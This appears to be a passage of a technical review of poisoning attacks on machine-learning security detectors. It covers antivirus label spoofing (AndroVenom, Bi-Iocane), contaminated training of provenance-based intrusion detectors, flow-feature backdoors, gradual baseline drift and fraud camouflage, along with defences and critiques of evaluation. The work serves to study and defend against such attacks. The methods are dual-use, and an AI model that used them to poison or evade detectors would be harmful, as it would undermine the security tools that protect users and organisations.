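Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, which are exact fingerprints of known malicious files or patterns of bytes found in them. A single match can be enough for a verdict. A learned detector instead combines many features of the whole file, so a small change usually has little effect on its result. An attacker can exploit this difference. If $s(x)$ is the label that the scanners give to a file $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the set of features that the detector computes from it, the attacker needs an altered copy $x'$ for which

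$$s(x') \neq s(x), \qquad \phi(x') \approx \phi(x)$$

The scanners mislabel the copy, but the detector's features for it are almost the same as for the original. A detector trained on enough such copies will probably mislabel the original too.

The attacker doesn't need access to the labels, because the scanners assign the false ones. The attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because the attacker leaves the target unchanged and doesn't need to add a trigger to it.

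By poisoning the training data, an attacker can try to get their own malware classified as harmless or somebody else's harmless program flagged as malware. A competitor or a government could use the second tactic to drive a program off the market.

The property that Ling and colleagues cite in favour of graphs helps the attacker here. If small changes to a file's bytes don't change its graph, the mislabelled copy has almost the same graph as the target, which the attack requires.

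### Earlier attacks on malware detectors

Most earlier attacks targeted the detector's features. Lan and colleagues list 15 poisoning attacks on malware detectors from 2018 to 2025. One of the best known is the explanation-guided backdoor that Severi and colleagues published in 2021. They used a tool that explains a model's decisions to find the most influential features, and built the trigger from those. In this clean-label attack, the trigger is put into harmless files so that malware carrying it can pass. For Android, they used the features of Drebin, a detector that is not a GNN. These features are a long list of permissions, network addresses and calls to functions that Android provides (API calls).

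Only one of the 15 attacks, Xi and colleagues' GTA (described earlier), used call graphs as the detector's input. In GTA, the attacker supplied a tampered model, not just poisoned apps.

### AndroVenom

AndroVenom, an attack by Lan and colleagues, gets harmless Android apps flagged as malware. The attacker adds material that antivirus engines recognise as malicious, in a part of the app that common learned detectors don't examine. The added material never runs, so the app remains harmless.

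Lan and colleagues submitted 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. On average, 13 of the 62 engines available at the time flagged each app, with a standard deviation of 2. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that the researchers had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, so the added material must have caused the detections. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

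Thirteen detections would exceed a threshold of ten, so a dataset builder using that threshold would label most of the altered apps malicious. Under Chen and colleagues' threshold of 15, most of them would count as neither harmless nor malicious and be left out of the training set. Two other apps that Lan and colleagues altered as case studies drew 22 detections each, so a determined attacker could probably reach the higher threshold too.

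They simulated the rest of the attack to avoid polluting VirusTotal further. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, with 80% for training. None of the five detectors was a GNN. Three used Drebin's features. The fourth used MaMaDroid's, which record how often one kind of API call follows another. The fifth used MalScan's, which measure how central each function is in an app's function call graph. These measurements went into a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so no message passing took place.

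The first simulation relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as "malicious". The table gives the share of malware each detector caught when its alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps.

| Features and model | Original | 1% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, ordinary neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% |
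| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues say in their introduction that poisoning 1% of the data can cut detection by 15%. In these results, the loss ranged from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, and only the neural network lost more than four points.

Even these differences are uncertain. The test set had about 4,000 harmless apps, so a 0.1% limit allowed about four false alarms. The alarm threshold therefore depended on very few apps, and results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points in the neural network's detection rate. MalScan's detector did slightly better with 5% of the data poisoned (67.0%) than with 1%. At 20%, the damage is clear for every detector, but an attacker would have to get more than 6,000 mislabelled apps into a training set of this size.

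Getting one chosen app flagged took much less poisoned data. The target was TikTok, which all the original detectors classified as harmless. Lan and colleagues added five slightly different copies of its features, labelled "malicious", to the training data, a poisoning rate of 0.015%. With a limit of 1% false alarms, the attack succeeded in every run against four of the five detectors and in 80% of runs against the neural network. Detection of actual malware hardly changed.

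Stricter limits on false alarms made the attack less reliable. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the attack with five copies worked in 90% of runs against the MaMaDroid detector and 80% against MalScan, but never against the linear model or the boosted trees. Even 1,000 copies never made the linear model flag TikTok at this setting.

These percentages concern a single app over repeated training runs, so they don't show how often the attack would work on other apps. Lan and colleagues also altered TikTok's features directly instead of building real copies of the app. A real copy would lack the developer's digital signature, and antivirus companies could use a list of trusted signatures to protect well-known apps, though small developers would be less likely to be on that list.

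One tested defence deletes training examples whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. It failed because the attacker's copies were each other's nearest neighbours and all had the same false label. With 100 copies and a 1% limit on false alarms, the attack still succeeded every time against MalScan's detector. Even without an attack, the defence cut that detector's detection rate from 66.8% to 18.5% with false alarms limited to 0.1%.

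### Bi-Iocane

AndroVenom works only if the detector ignores the part of the app where the attacker adds material. Bi-Iocane, an attack by Yang and colleagues, does not have this requirement. It finds small changes to a Windows program that switch the scanners' verdicts from malicious to benign or the reverse, and it relies on the learned detector's features staying roughly the same. The attacker can query the scanners but knows nothing about the detector.

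Yang and colleagues ran 13 commercial and free antivirus engines on their own computers and first attacked each one separately. On average, they got 91% of malicious files past an engine. The lowest rate was 83%, for Microsoft Defender. They also found changes that made ten of the engines flag an average of 86% of harmless files.

They then combined the engines, counting a file as harmless only if all 13 cleared it and as malicious if any flagged it. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the original detectors had all classified correctly, so any later mistakes on them came from the poisoning. For each target, the researchers added between 5 and 100 mislabelled copies to the training data and retrained the detectors from scratch.

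MalGraph was the only GNN among the eight. The others used file statistics, raw bytes, file headers, sequences of instructions, or pictures made from the file's bytes. The table gives the share of the 60 original, unaltered targets that the poisoned detectors misclassified:

| Copies per target | Share of training data, all targets together | MalGraph | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 48% | 56% |
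| 10 | 0.4% | 50% | 70% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 67% | 82% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 77% | 83% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 90% | 92% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a poisoning rate of only 0.06%, which is 100 copies of one program in the training data. But the 92% comes from detectors poisoned with copies of all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.7% of the data. They also tested the lower rate on two targets separately, the WannaCry ransomware and the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 copies of the target, all eight detectors classified WannaCry as harmless and Kaspersky's program as malware.

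With few copies, MalGraph was somewhat harder to poison than the average detector. One might have expected the opposite if its graphs had stayed exactly the same, so some of the changes may have fallen within the program's code and altered its graph. With 100 copies, MalGraph misclassified 54 of the 60 targets. If these targets are typical of other programs, its true misclassification rate is probably between 80% and 95%.

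Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. On unaltered files, the original MalGraph had an F1 of 96.4% and the poisoned version had 96.0%. The average F1 across all eight detectors fell by less than a tenth of a point.

Yang and colleagues tried six defences against the strongest version of the attack. Five removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before retraining. The poisoned files made up less than that, so a perfect filter would have caught them all. The defence that worked best on average removed examples according to how well the model fitted them, and it lowered the attack success rate from 92% to 82%. SCAn, which looks for classes that seem to contain two distinct groups of examples, worked best for MalGraph and reduced the rate from 90% to 67%. The sixth defence trained several models on separate parts of the data and combined their answers, which brought MalGraph's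 rate down to 74%. These defences mostly rely on poisoned examples looking unusual, but the poisoned files in this attack were nearly ordinary programs with the wrong label.

### Would the false labels reach a real training set?

The results with 13 engines don't carry over fully to VirusTotal, which has more than 70. Yang and colleagues submitted altered versions of 30 harmless and 30 malicious files. The harmless files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above the usual thresholds for labelling a file malicious. The malicious files fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, so a dataset builder would still have labelled them correctly. Yang and colleagues think that changes aimed at more engines might get malware labelled harmless, but they couldn't test this because VirusTotal limits the number of queries.

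An attacker's false label may also be temporary, because engines correct some of their mistakes as they update. A dataset builder who waits a year and collects the verdicts again may get the right label for the spoofed file.

The dataset's builder must also select the altered files. HiGraph's apps came from AndroZoo, which collects mainly from app stores, so uploading a file to VirusTotal would not have been enough to get it into HiGraph. HiGraph contains about one in 40 of the apps AndroZoo held in 2022. If Chen and colleagues had chosen apps at random, an attacker would have needed about 200 altered copies in the archive to expect five in the dataset. Researchers who download samples directly from VirusTotal are more exposed.

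Both attacks rely on many near-identical copies, which dataset builders can look for. Lan and colleagues suggest searching for apps that have almost the same features but conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting how many similar files a training set may contain, or how much weight they receive. Neither group tested its suggestion. Yang and colleagues' experiments used at least five copies per target, so they don't show how much an attacker could achieve if the limit were one.

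## How do graph networks detect intrusions, and can they learn to treat an attack as normal?

The malware detectors above learn from labels that antivirus engines supply. Most graph-based intrusion detectors instead use the anomaly-based approach described earlier and learn only from a record of a computer's ordinary activity. An attacker has no labels to falsify, but if the attack is already under way during the training period, the detector can learn to treat it as ordinary activity.

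### Finding an attack in a record of activity

Suppose a browser writes a file to disk, the file runs as a new process, and the process contacts an address outside the company. The provenance graph has four nodes (browser, file, process and address) and three links. A browser that downloads a software update can produce the same graph, so a detector needs more context to identify an attack, such as what else the new process does and whether any program has contacted that address before.

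*KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer version from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attackers exploited a flaw in Firefox to write a file to the victim's disk, ran it with full administrator rights, and used it to download two more malicious programs from an outside server. A few days later, they took over the computer's mail process and used it to look for other machines on the network. About 3,100 of the 32.4 million recorded events belonged to the attack, or about one in 10,000.

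Researchers test most provenance-based detectors on recordings from these exercises. The recordings, such as THEIA and CADETS, are named after the software that made them.

### ThreaTrace: guessing what each node is

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *THREATRACE*, start from the idea that a malicious process behaves unlike other processes. Their detector learns to guess what type of thing a node is from what it does, and treats a wrong guess as suspicious. It works in five steps:

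1. It counts each node's incoming and outgoing links of every type, such as reads and writes. In the Firefox attack, the process that scanned the network had 25,301 outgoing links of a single type.
2. A GraphSAGE network combines these counts with those of nodes up to two steps away and outputs a probability for each node type, such as process, file or network connection.
3. Training compares the guess with the node's actual type. The log already records the type, so nobody has to label anything.
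4. A web browser and a background service are both processes but behave very differently, so one network can't learn every role. Nodes that the first network gets wrong, or gets right without enough confidence, go to a second network, whose failures go to a third, and so on until some network recognises every training node.
5. In use, the detector flags a node if none of the networks confidently recognises its type. It then waits for a while, because a harmless program can look odd when it has only just started, and raises an alarm if more than two nodes remain flagged.

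"Confidently" means the correct type's probability is more than 1.5 times the next highest. If a network gives a process a 60% probability of being a process and 30% of being a file, the ratio is 2 and the node passes. At 50% and 40%, the ratio is 1.25, so the node passes only if one of the other networks identifies it correctly with a ratio above 1.5.

Wang and colleagues report that ThreaTrace found 12,848 of the 12,852 attack nodes in CADETS with 1,361 false alarms, a precision of 90%. A later audit found that these figures depend heavily on how the team counted a correct alarm.

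### Kairos: guessing what happens next

Cheng and colleagues' detector, Kairos, predicts events instead of node types. It distinguishes nine kinds of event, such as a process reading a file or sending data to an address.

1. Each node starts with features based on its file path or network address, so two files in the same folder start out similar.
2. Each node also has a memory, a list of 100 numbers that the detector updates after every event involving it. A node's memory therefore reflects the order of its past events as well as its neighbours.
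3. When an event occurs, a GNN combines the memories of the two nodes involved and of up to 20 neighbours each, as they stood just before the event.
4. A small ordinary network turns the result into a probability for each of the nine kinds of event.
5. The detector compares this prediction with what actually happened:

$$\text{error} = -\ln P(\text{observed kind of event})$$

The error is 0.11 if the detector gave the observed event a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave the event 1%. Training on ordinary activity reduces these errors, so a large error later means the event was unusual for those nodes at that time.

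Single unusual events are common on a busy computer, so Kairos looks for connected ones. It divides time into 15-minute windows and marks a node as suspicious if the node rarely appeared in the training record and took part in an event with an unusually large error. Windows that share a suspicious node form a group, even if they are days apart. The group's score is the product of its windows' scores, so two windows that score 3 and 4 give a group score of 12. If the group's score passes a threshold, Kairos raises an alarm and extracts the most closely connected suspicious events. For the Firefox attack, this reduced 32.4 million events to a graph of about 30 links, which an analyst can read in a few minutes.

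Across seven DARPA datasets, Kairos flagged all 59 time windows that contained an attack and 36 of the 2,376 that didn't. Cheng and colleagues argue that 20 of the 36 should not count as false alarms, because they involved programs the attacker had already compromised. That is reasonable, although they were judging their own detector. The 59 windows come from a handful of attacks, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that Kairos would catch other kinds.

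### E-GraphSAGE: judging network flows

ThreaTrace and Kairos need recording software on every computer. A company can also watch its network traffic, which routers and firewalls summarise as flows. A flow records one connection between two endpoints, with features such as its duration and the number of packets sent each way.

E-GraphSAGE makes the endpoints nodes and the flows links. Every node starts with the same features, so all the information comes from the links. In each round, an endpoint averages the features of its flows and combines the result with its own description. To judge a flow, the detector places the descriptions of its two endpoints side by side:

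$$z_{uv} = [\,z_u,\ z_v\,]$$

A final layer uses $z_{uv}$ to classify a flow as benign or as a particular kind of attack. Two flows between the same two endpoints therefore get the same label.

This helps with attacks in which no single flow looks unusual. If an infected camera sends 500 one-packet flows, and a laptop sends one such flow among downloads of thousands of packets, these one-packet flows have identical features, but the camera's average is one packet per flow and the laptop's is far higher. However, the average doesn't record the number of flows, so a camera that sent two one-packet flows would have the same average as one that sent 500.

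Unlike ThreaTrace and Kairos, E-GraphSAGE trains on labeled network flows, including examples of attacks. It therefore doesn't need an attack-free training period, but the labels must be correct.

### Different scores for the same alarms

A detector's precision depends on which nodes count as part of the attack and how close an alarm has to be to one of them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by scoring the same 994 ThreaTrace alarms on CADETS in four ways. The scoring used two lists of attack nodes, one that came with ThreaTrace and one that came with Orthrus, a GNN-based detector from 2025.

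| List of attack nodes | Precision if the alarm must be on a listed node | Precision if the alarm can be up to two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's (12,852 nodes) | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus's (46 nodes) | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

The 93.8% comes from the rule that Wang and colleagues used in their own evaluation. It counts every listed node within two steps of an alarm as detected, and counts an alarm as false only if no listed node is within two steps. Suppose a detector raises ten alarms, all on harmless nodes, and only one of them is next to any listed files, but it is next to 1,000. Strictly, the detector's precision is 0%, but under the two-step rule it has 1,000 correct detections and nine false alarms, a precision of 99.1%.

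Wang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that an analyst who investigates an alarm will look at the surrounding nodes anyway. They say this takes little work because a node in these data has on average only 1.8 others within two steps. But 843 of the 994 alarms still counted as false, so ThreaTrace's precision depends on the other 151, which account for 12,847 detected nodes. That is about 85 nodes per alarm, far more than the average of 1.8.

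The list of attack nodes can matter even more than the rule. MAGIC, another GNN-based detector, had a precision of 94.4% on CADETS with ThreaTrace's list and less than 0.1% with Orthrus's. Much of that gap was unavoidable because ThreaTrace's list has 12,852 nodes and Orthrus's has only 46. To find nearly all of ThreaTrace's nodes at 94.4% precision, MAGIC must have flagged about 13,500 nodes. Even if those had included all 46 on Orthrus's list, its precision would have been only 0.3%.

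Moon and colleagues don't claim that either list is right. Cheng and colleagues had already criticised ThreaTrace's list because it includes uninvolved nodes up to two steps from the attack. Under the two-step rule, an alarm four steps from the attack can therefore count as correct. A very short list can have the opposite fault and penalise a detector for finding real traces that the list omits.

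### Orthrus and a simpler rival

Orthrus predicts the type of each event, as Kairos does, but raises alarms about individual nodes. A node's score is the largest prediction error among its events. Orthrus flags the node if its score exceeds the highest score from a validation period, which consists of ordinary activity held back from training.

Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of Orthrus on each of two datasets, CADETS and THEIA, and ten on a third, ClearScope. They counted how many of the highest-scoring nodes an analyst would have to check to see at least one node from every attack. The average was 15 nodes on ClearScope, 1,228 on CADETS and 15,377 on THEIA, a number few analysts could check.

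A detector called Velox, which makes the same kind of prediction without message passing, needed 47, 1,174 and 443. Neither was better on all three datasets, so these results don't show that a GNN is necessary. Before making the comparison, Moon and colleagues corrected a flaw in Velox's released code that had accidentally given it some information about how many links each node had.

They also found that the code for Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC used the test labels to choose which version of the model, or which threshold, to report. A company couldn't do this because it doesn't know in advance which events are part of an attack. Moon and colleagues measured the effect on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for ranking every attack above harmless activity. When they used the final version of each model instead, Orthrus's average score fell from 0.53 to 0.28 on CADETS and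 from 0.57 to 0.27 on THEIA.

### When the training period contains an attack

Cheng and colleagues assume that no attacker is present during Kairos's training. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption and suggest collecting training data while users run only trusted software and visit only trusted sites. That may be possible for a new server with one job but is difficult for hundreds of office computers in daily use. The attackers in the DARPA exercise waited several days between steps, and a real intruder might wait longer.

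A simplified version of Kairos shows why contamination matters. Suppose that in the training data, a program in a certain situation reads a file 1,000 times and never sends data out. The trained detector gives "send" a probability of 0.1%, so the first such event has an error of 6.9. If an intruder had also used the program to send data 50 times during training, "send" would make up 50 of 1,050 events, or 4.8%, and its error would be only 3.0. With an alarm threshold of 4, the detector would no longer raise an alarm.

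Contamination can also raise the detection threshold. Orthrus sets its threshold at the highest score seen during the validation period. If ordinary activity scores at most 4 but one unnoticed attack event scores 9, the detector will ignore everything up to 9 from then on. This method is sensitive to small changes in the data even without an attacker. When Moon and colleagues shortened the validation period for one detector on CADETS, its typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464 because the shorter period did not include the highest ordinary scores.

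Published results can hide the problem if researchers clean the training data in ways that a company couldn't. Moon and colleagues found that MAGIC's code removes links to known attack nodes from the training record. A company could do the same only if it had already found the attack.

Cheng and colleagues trained Kairos on data that included an attack, following a test used for ShadeWatcher, an earlier detector. The training data included one day of the attack, and the test used the next day. Detection barely suffered, but they call such tests misleading because the attackers did different things on the two days. A detector that has learned to treat a file download as normal may still flag a network scan. A proper test would have the same kind of attack activity in both the training and test data, and Cheng and colleagues say that nobody has published a suitable dataset.

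### MirGuard's poisoning experiments

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, measured how poisoned training data affect ThreaTrace, MAGIC and FLASH, all of which use GNNs. They assume an attacker who can alter the activity record during training, and they tested two attacks:

- Structure poisoning adds or changes links and nodes. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker alters 5% of the nodes and 5% of the links.
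- Feature poisoning swaps the starting features of some nodes with those of others, so that a file might get the features of a process.

Both attacks alter the data at random to make the detector less accurate overall. Neither plants traces of a particular intrusion, so they don't show whether a detector would learn to treat a chosen intrusion as normal.

This table gives the F1 scores after structure poisoning. The scores without poisoning match those Sang and colleagues report for CADETS elsewhere in the paper, so the experiment probably used that dataset.

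| Poisoning rate | ThreaTrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 66.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 58.9% | 63.1% | 52.2% | 89.9% |

The three older detectors lost 15 to 16 points at the lowest rate. At the 50% rate, FLASH's precision and F1 imply that it found about 48% of the attack nodes, compared with about 93% for MirGuard.

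Feature poisoning seems to have done less damage, but some of the reported results can't be right. For FLASH at a 50% poisoning rate, Sang and colleagues report a precision of 79.0% and an F1 of 93.1%. With that precision, F1 can't exceed 88.3% even if the detector finds every attack node. The figures for FLASH at the two lower rates have the same problem, as do some of MAGIC's. The structure-poisoning figures are at least consistent with one another.

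### How MirGuard resists random changes

MirGuard trains its GNN on altered copies of the activity graph so that small changes affect its descriptions less. It makes two copies of a graph and changes up to half of each by adding or removing links and nodes, or by swapping features between nodes of the same type. It allows only links that could occur on a real computer, such as a process writing to a file, but not a file contacting a network address.

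The GNN, a graph attention network with two layers, then describes both copies. Training rewards it for giving them similar descriptions and for giving unrelated graphs different ones. This is contrastive learning, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(p_i, p_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(p_i, p_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ describe the two copies, and the sum runs over all the candidates compared with $p_i$, including unrelated graphs. The function $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With $\tau$ at 0.5 and one unrelated graph, the loss is 0.18 if $p_i$ has a similarity of 0.9 to the other copy and 0.1 to the unrelated graph. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.78.

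After training, MirGuard sorts the descriptions of ordinary activity into clusters and records the centre of each. To get a new node's anomaly score, it measures the distance from the node to the nearest centre and divides it by the average of that distance in training. If the average is 2 and the new node is 7 away, the score is 3.5. MirGuard flags the node if the score exceeds a threshold.

The extra robustness added little training time. MirGuard trained in 214 seconds, compared with 151 for MAGIC and 2,780 for ThreaTrace. Sang and colleagues also tested MirGuard against a form of evasion in which changes are made after training, and it again did better than the others.

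The poisoning test suited MirGuard well, because its training already includes many random changes like the attacker's. Sang and colleagues did not test a planted intrusion. If the training record contained many similar traces of one attack, those traces could form their own cluster, and a later repeat would be close to its centre. MirGuard might then treat the repeat as normal, however well it ignores random changes.

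The attacks would also be hard to carry out. CADETS has about 1.6 million harmless nodes and 3.3 million links, so even a rate of 10% would probably mean altering tens of thousands of each. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that so many changes are difficult to hide. They also assume that the logging software records events correctly. Under that assumption, an intruder could add links by running programs and opening files, but would have to tamper with the log to swap the features of existing nodes.

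Sang and colleagues used ThreaTrace's list of attack nodes, so the F1 scores could be much lower with a different list. The drop caused by poisoning is more trustworthy than the scores, because the researchers used the same list before and after.

### Contaminated data in a water-treatment plant

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a detector can learn to accept an attack in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*. They put records of real attacks into training data that were supposed to contain only normal operation. The data came from a water-treatment testbed, and each record held 44 measurements and settings from the plant. None of the 11 detectors they tested was a GNN.

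They added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data. They chose these records at random in one version and took those closest to the average normal record in another. A third version added noise to some of the normal records instead of adding attacks.

Adding attack records did much more damage than adding noise. It did the most harm to detectors that judge a record by its distance from nearby training records or by how densely those records are packed. This makes sense, because a few bad examples may be enough to mislead such a detector. Suppose a new attack is at a distance of 9 from the nearest normal record. If the training data also contain a similar attack at a distance of 1, a detector that scores records by their distance to the nearest training record will give the new attack a 1 instead of a 9. MAGIC also uses nearest neighbours to judge the descriptions from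 its GNN, so it might have the same weakness.

Isolation forests, which measure how easily random splits separate a record from the rest, remained relatively stable. So did principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how the measurements usually vary together. The neural networks were less stable than these two methods, but not the least stable. A detector's accuracy on clean data didn't predict how well it would withstand contamination.

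The experiment probably made things easier for the attacker in one respect. For 10 of the 11 detectors, Ozbek and colleagues pooled the records and split them into training and test sets without keeping each attack together. The records they added to training and the records they tested could therefore come from the same attack and be nearly identical. In the ShadeWatcher test, the attacker's activity changed from day to day, which favoured the detector. A real intruder who repeats a technique with small changes would probably fall between these two cases.

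The experiment also favoured the defender because Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using correctly labelled data that included attacks. If the contamination had reached those data, the thresholds could have been wrong too.

### A backdoor in a flow-based detector

Detectors that learn from labelled flows may need far less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as few as ten in every million training flows (0.001%). The model was an ordinary neural network with five hidden layers, not a GNN, and it classified each flow separately as benign or as one of several kinds of attack.

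The trigger was a chosen value for one feature of the flow. Timing features, such as the total time between packets, worked best, with attack success rates close to the highest even when very little of the training data was poisoned. Features that record packets per second usually needed more poisoned data. Accuracy on clean data stayed almost the same.

Poisoning may not explain all of this success. Spelter and colleagues found that even models trained on clean data often changed their classification when a single feature changed. In one poisoned model, altering any one of several features outside the trigger made at least 80% of attack flows look benign. As with Zhang and colleagues' subgraph triggers, it is important to compare the attack's success rate with how often the same trigger fools a model trained on clean data.

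This sensitivity also makes the trigger harder to find. Spelter and colleagues trained a second network on a small set of trusted data to imitate the first one on benign traffic. They changed each feature in both networks and looked for the features whose effects differed most. The method ranked the trigger first when it was the flow's duration. When the trigger was the total time between incoming packets, it ranked second, behind a feature the attacker hadn't used, so an analyst might have to investigate several candidates.

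A similar backdoor might work on E-GraphSAGE, which uses the same kind of flow features. But E-GraphSAGE averages the features of all of an endpoint's flows, so ordinary flows at the same endpoint would dilute the effect of one altered flow. An attacker might have to alter many flows or use an endpoint with no other traffic. Spelter and colleagues' results can't show whether this is true, because their model doesn't average features across neighbours.

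### Retraining and slow drift

Even a detector first trained on clean data needs retraining as people install new programs and change how they work. In one DARPA recording, Kairos raised false alarms about a screen-capture program that had not appeared in training. Cheng and colleagues retrained it on the time windows that had caused false alarms on 15 May 2019 and tested it on data from 17 May. Retraining removed that day's two false alarms, and Kairos still detected all six attack windows.

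An intruder could exploit retraining, because the new data no longer come from a controlled period. An administrator would provide some protection by checking the alarm before deciding that a window was harmless. But the administrator checks a summary of a few dozen links, while Kairos retrains on everything recorded in the 15-minute window. In the Firefox attack, the summary left out Firefox's connections to two malicious addresses, because browsers contact unfamiliar addresses all the time. If an administrator approved a window with similar activity missing from its summary, the detector would train on that activity as normal.

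The way ThreaTrace is updated could make such a mistake permanent. Wang and colleagues recommend training additional networks on new benign data and on false alarms, without changing the existing ones. A node passes if any one of the networks recognises it, so an additional network can't flag a node that another has cleared. If the data for one update includes an attack, later clean updates won't correct the mistake, and the owner would have to find and remove the affected network.

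An intruder can also shift the detector's baseline gradually. Suppose a simple detector, not a GNN, raises an alarm when a computer sends out more than 150% of the previous month's daily average. If the computer normally sends 100 megabytes a day, a sudden rise to 1,000 megabytes would set off the alarm. If the intruder instead increases the daily amount by 40% each month, it passes 1,000 megabytes in the seventh month without an alarm, because each month's average sets the next month's threshold.

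Ozbek and colleagues cite attacks on industrial detectors that keep retraining, as well as a study in which an attack shifted what a PCA-based detector treats as normal. PCA was among the more stable methods in their own experiment, but they did not design their contamination to exploit any particular detector. An attacker who knows which method the defender uses could do more damage.

The experiments on ThreaTrace, Kairos and MirGuard didn't test gradual poisoning over repeated updates. Kairos may be harder to shift than the simple detector because its predictions depend on the order of events and on a node's neighbours. An intruder would have to make the whole sequence of activity familiar, not just one total. That would take more preparation, but some intruders stay in a network for months.

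## How do graph networks detect fraud, and what can fraudsters change?

A fraudster only has to open an account before his activity can enter a detector's training data, whereas an intruder has to break into a company's network first. The fraudster's payments and reviews become part of the graph that the detector searches, and usually part of the data its operator uses to retrain it.

### Accounts, phones and reviews as a graph

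Suppose 30 new customers each claim a welcome discount. Each claim looks ordinary on its own, but if all 30 accounts use the same two phones, a graph that includes phones as nodes will show the connection. Phones and cards cost money, so fraudsters have a reason to reuse them.

The best choice of nodes and links depends on the fraud. Li, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing Fraud Detection on Ethereum using Graph Neural Network*, take the transactions around each account on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and classify the resulting graph. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, made each of 45,954 Yelp reviews a node and used three kinds of link, called relations:

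| Two reviews share | Links |
|---|---|
| The same author | 49,315 |
| The same business and month | 573,616 |
| The same business and star rating | 3,402,743 |

The labels came from Yelp's own filter, which had marked 14.5% of the reviews as spam, so a detector trained on them learns to imitate that filter. Dou and colleagues also used a dataset from Amazon, where they labelled users as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", though fraudsters can cast such votes too.

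### Hiding among honest neighbours

Reviews by the same author usually had the same label, but when reviews were linked by star rating, only 5% of a fake review's neighbours were also fake. Dou and colleagues call this mixing relation camouflage, though they also attribute the low figure to the rarity of fake reviews. Some of the camouflage takes no effort, because a fake five-star review of a popular restaurant is automatically linked to every honest five-star review there.

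Averaging a fake review with mostly honest neighbours hides the fraud. Suppose fake reviews start with a suspicion score of 1 and honest ones with 0, and a fake review has 20 neighbours, one of them fake. Averaging its score with its neighbours' scores gives 2/21, or 0.095. An honest review with the same neighbours would get 0.048. If the network kept only each review's two most similar neighbours, the fake review would get 0.67 and the honest one 0.

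Similarity is hard to measure because fraudsters also disguise features, for instance by writing reviews with a language model. In the Yelp data, linked reviews had about equally similar features in all three relations, but how often they shared a label varied by relation.

Dou and colleagues' detector, CARE-GNN, therefore learns from labelled examples which neighbours to keep. A small network $g$ scores each node from its own description, and the similarity of nodes $v$ and $u$ is

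$$S(v,u) = 1 - |g(h_v) - g(h_u)|$$

Scores run from −1 to 1, and two nodes with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 have a similarity of 0.8. Within each relation, the detector keeps a share $p$ of each node's neighbours, choosing the most similar ones, with $p$ starting at 0.5. After each pass through the training data, it raises $p$ by 0.02 if the neighbours it kept for known fraudsters have become more similar to them, and lowers it by 0.02 otherwise. It stops adjusting $p$ when the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. Finally, it averages the remaining neighbours within each relation and adds the averages together, weighting each by its relation's $p$.

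### Did the filter help?

A later study complicates CARE-GNN's results. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) trained several detectors on the same Yelp reviews before attacking the detectors. Both research teams used 40% of the reviews for training. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fake review as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

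| Detector | Dou and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 54.0% | 84.6% |
| CARE-GNN | 75.7% | 82.4% |
| GAGA (2023) | – | 89.6% |

CARE-GNN was far ahead of the general-purpose GraphSAGE in Dou and colleagues' comparison, but slightly behind it in Choi and colleagues'. Dou and colleagues gave all their models one layer and the same settings, whereas Choi and colleagues used two layers for GraphSAGE and tuned its settings, so the original comparison probably exaggerated the benefit of filtering. On the Amazon data, CARE-GNN's small scoring network, which ignores links, did about as well as the whole detector.

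Newer detectors often keep dissimilar neighbours and process them separately. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and their distance from the node, so information about a fraudulent neighbour isn't lost by averaging it with honest ones. GAGA therefore depends on those labels being correct. *Grad*, discussed below, generates additional links to counter fraudsters' disguises.

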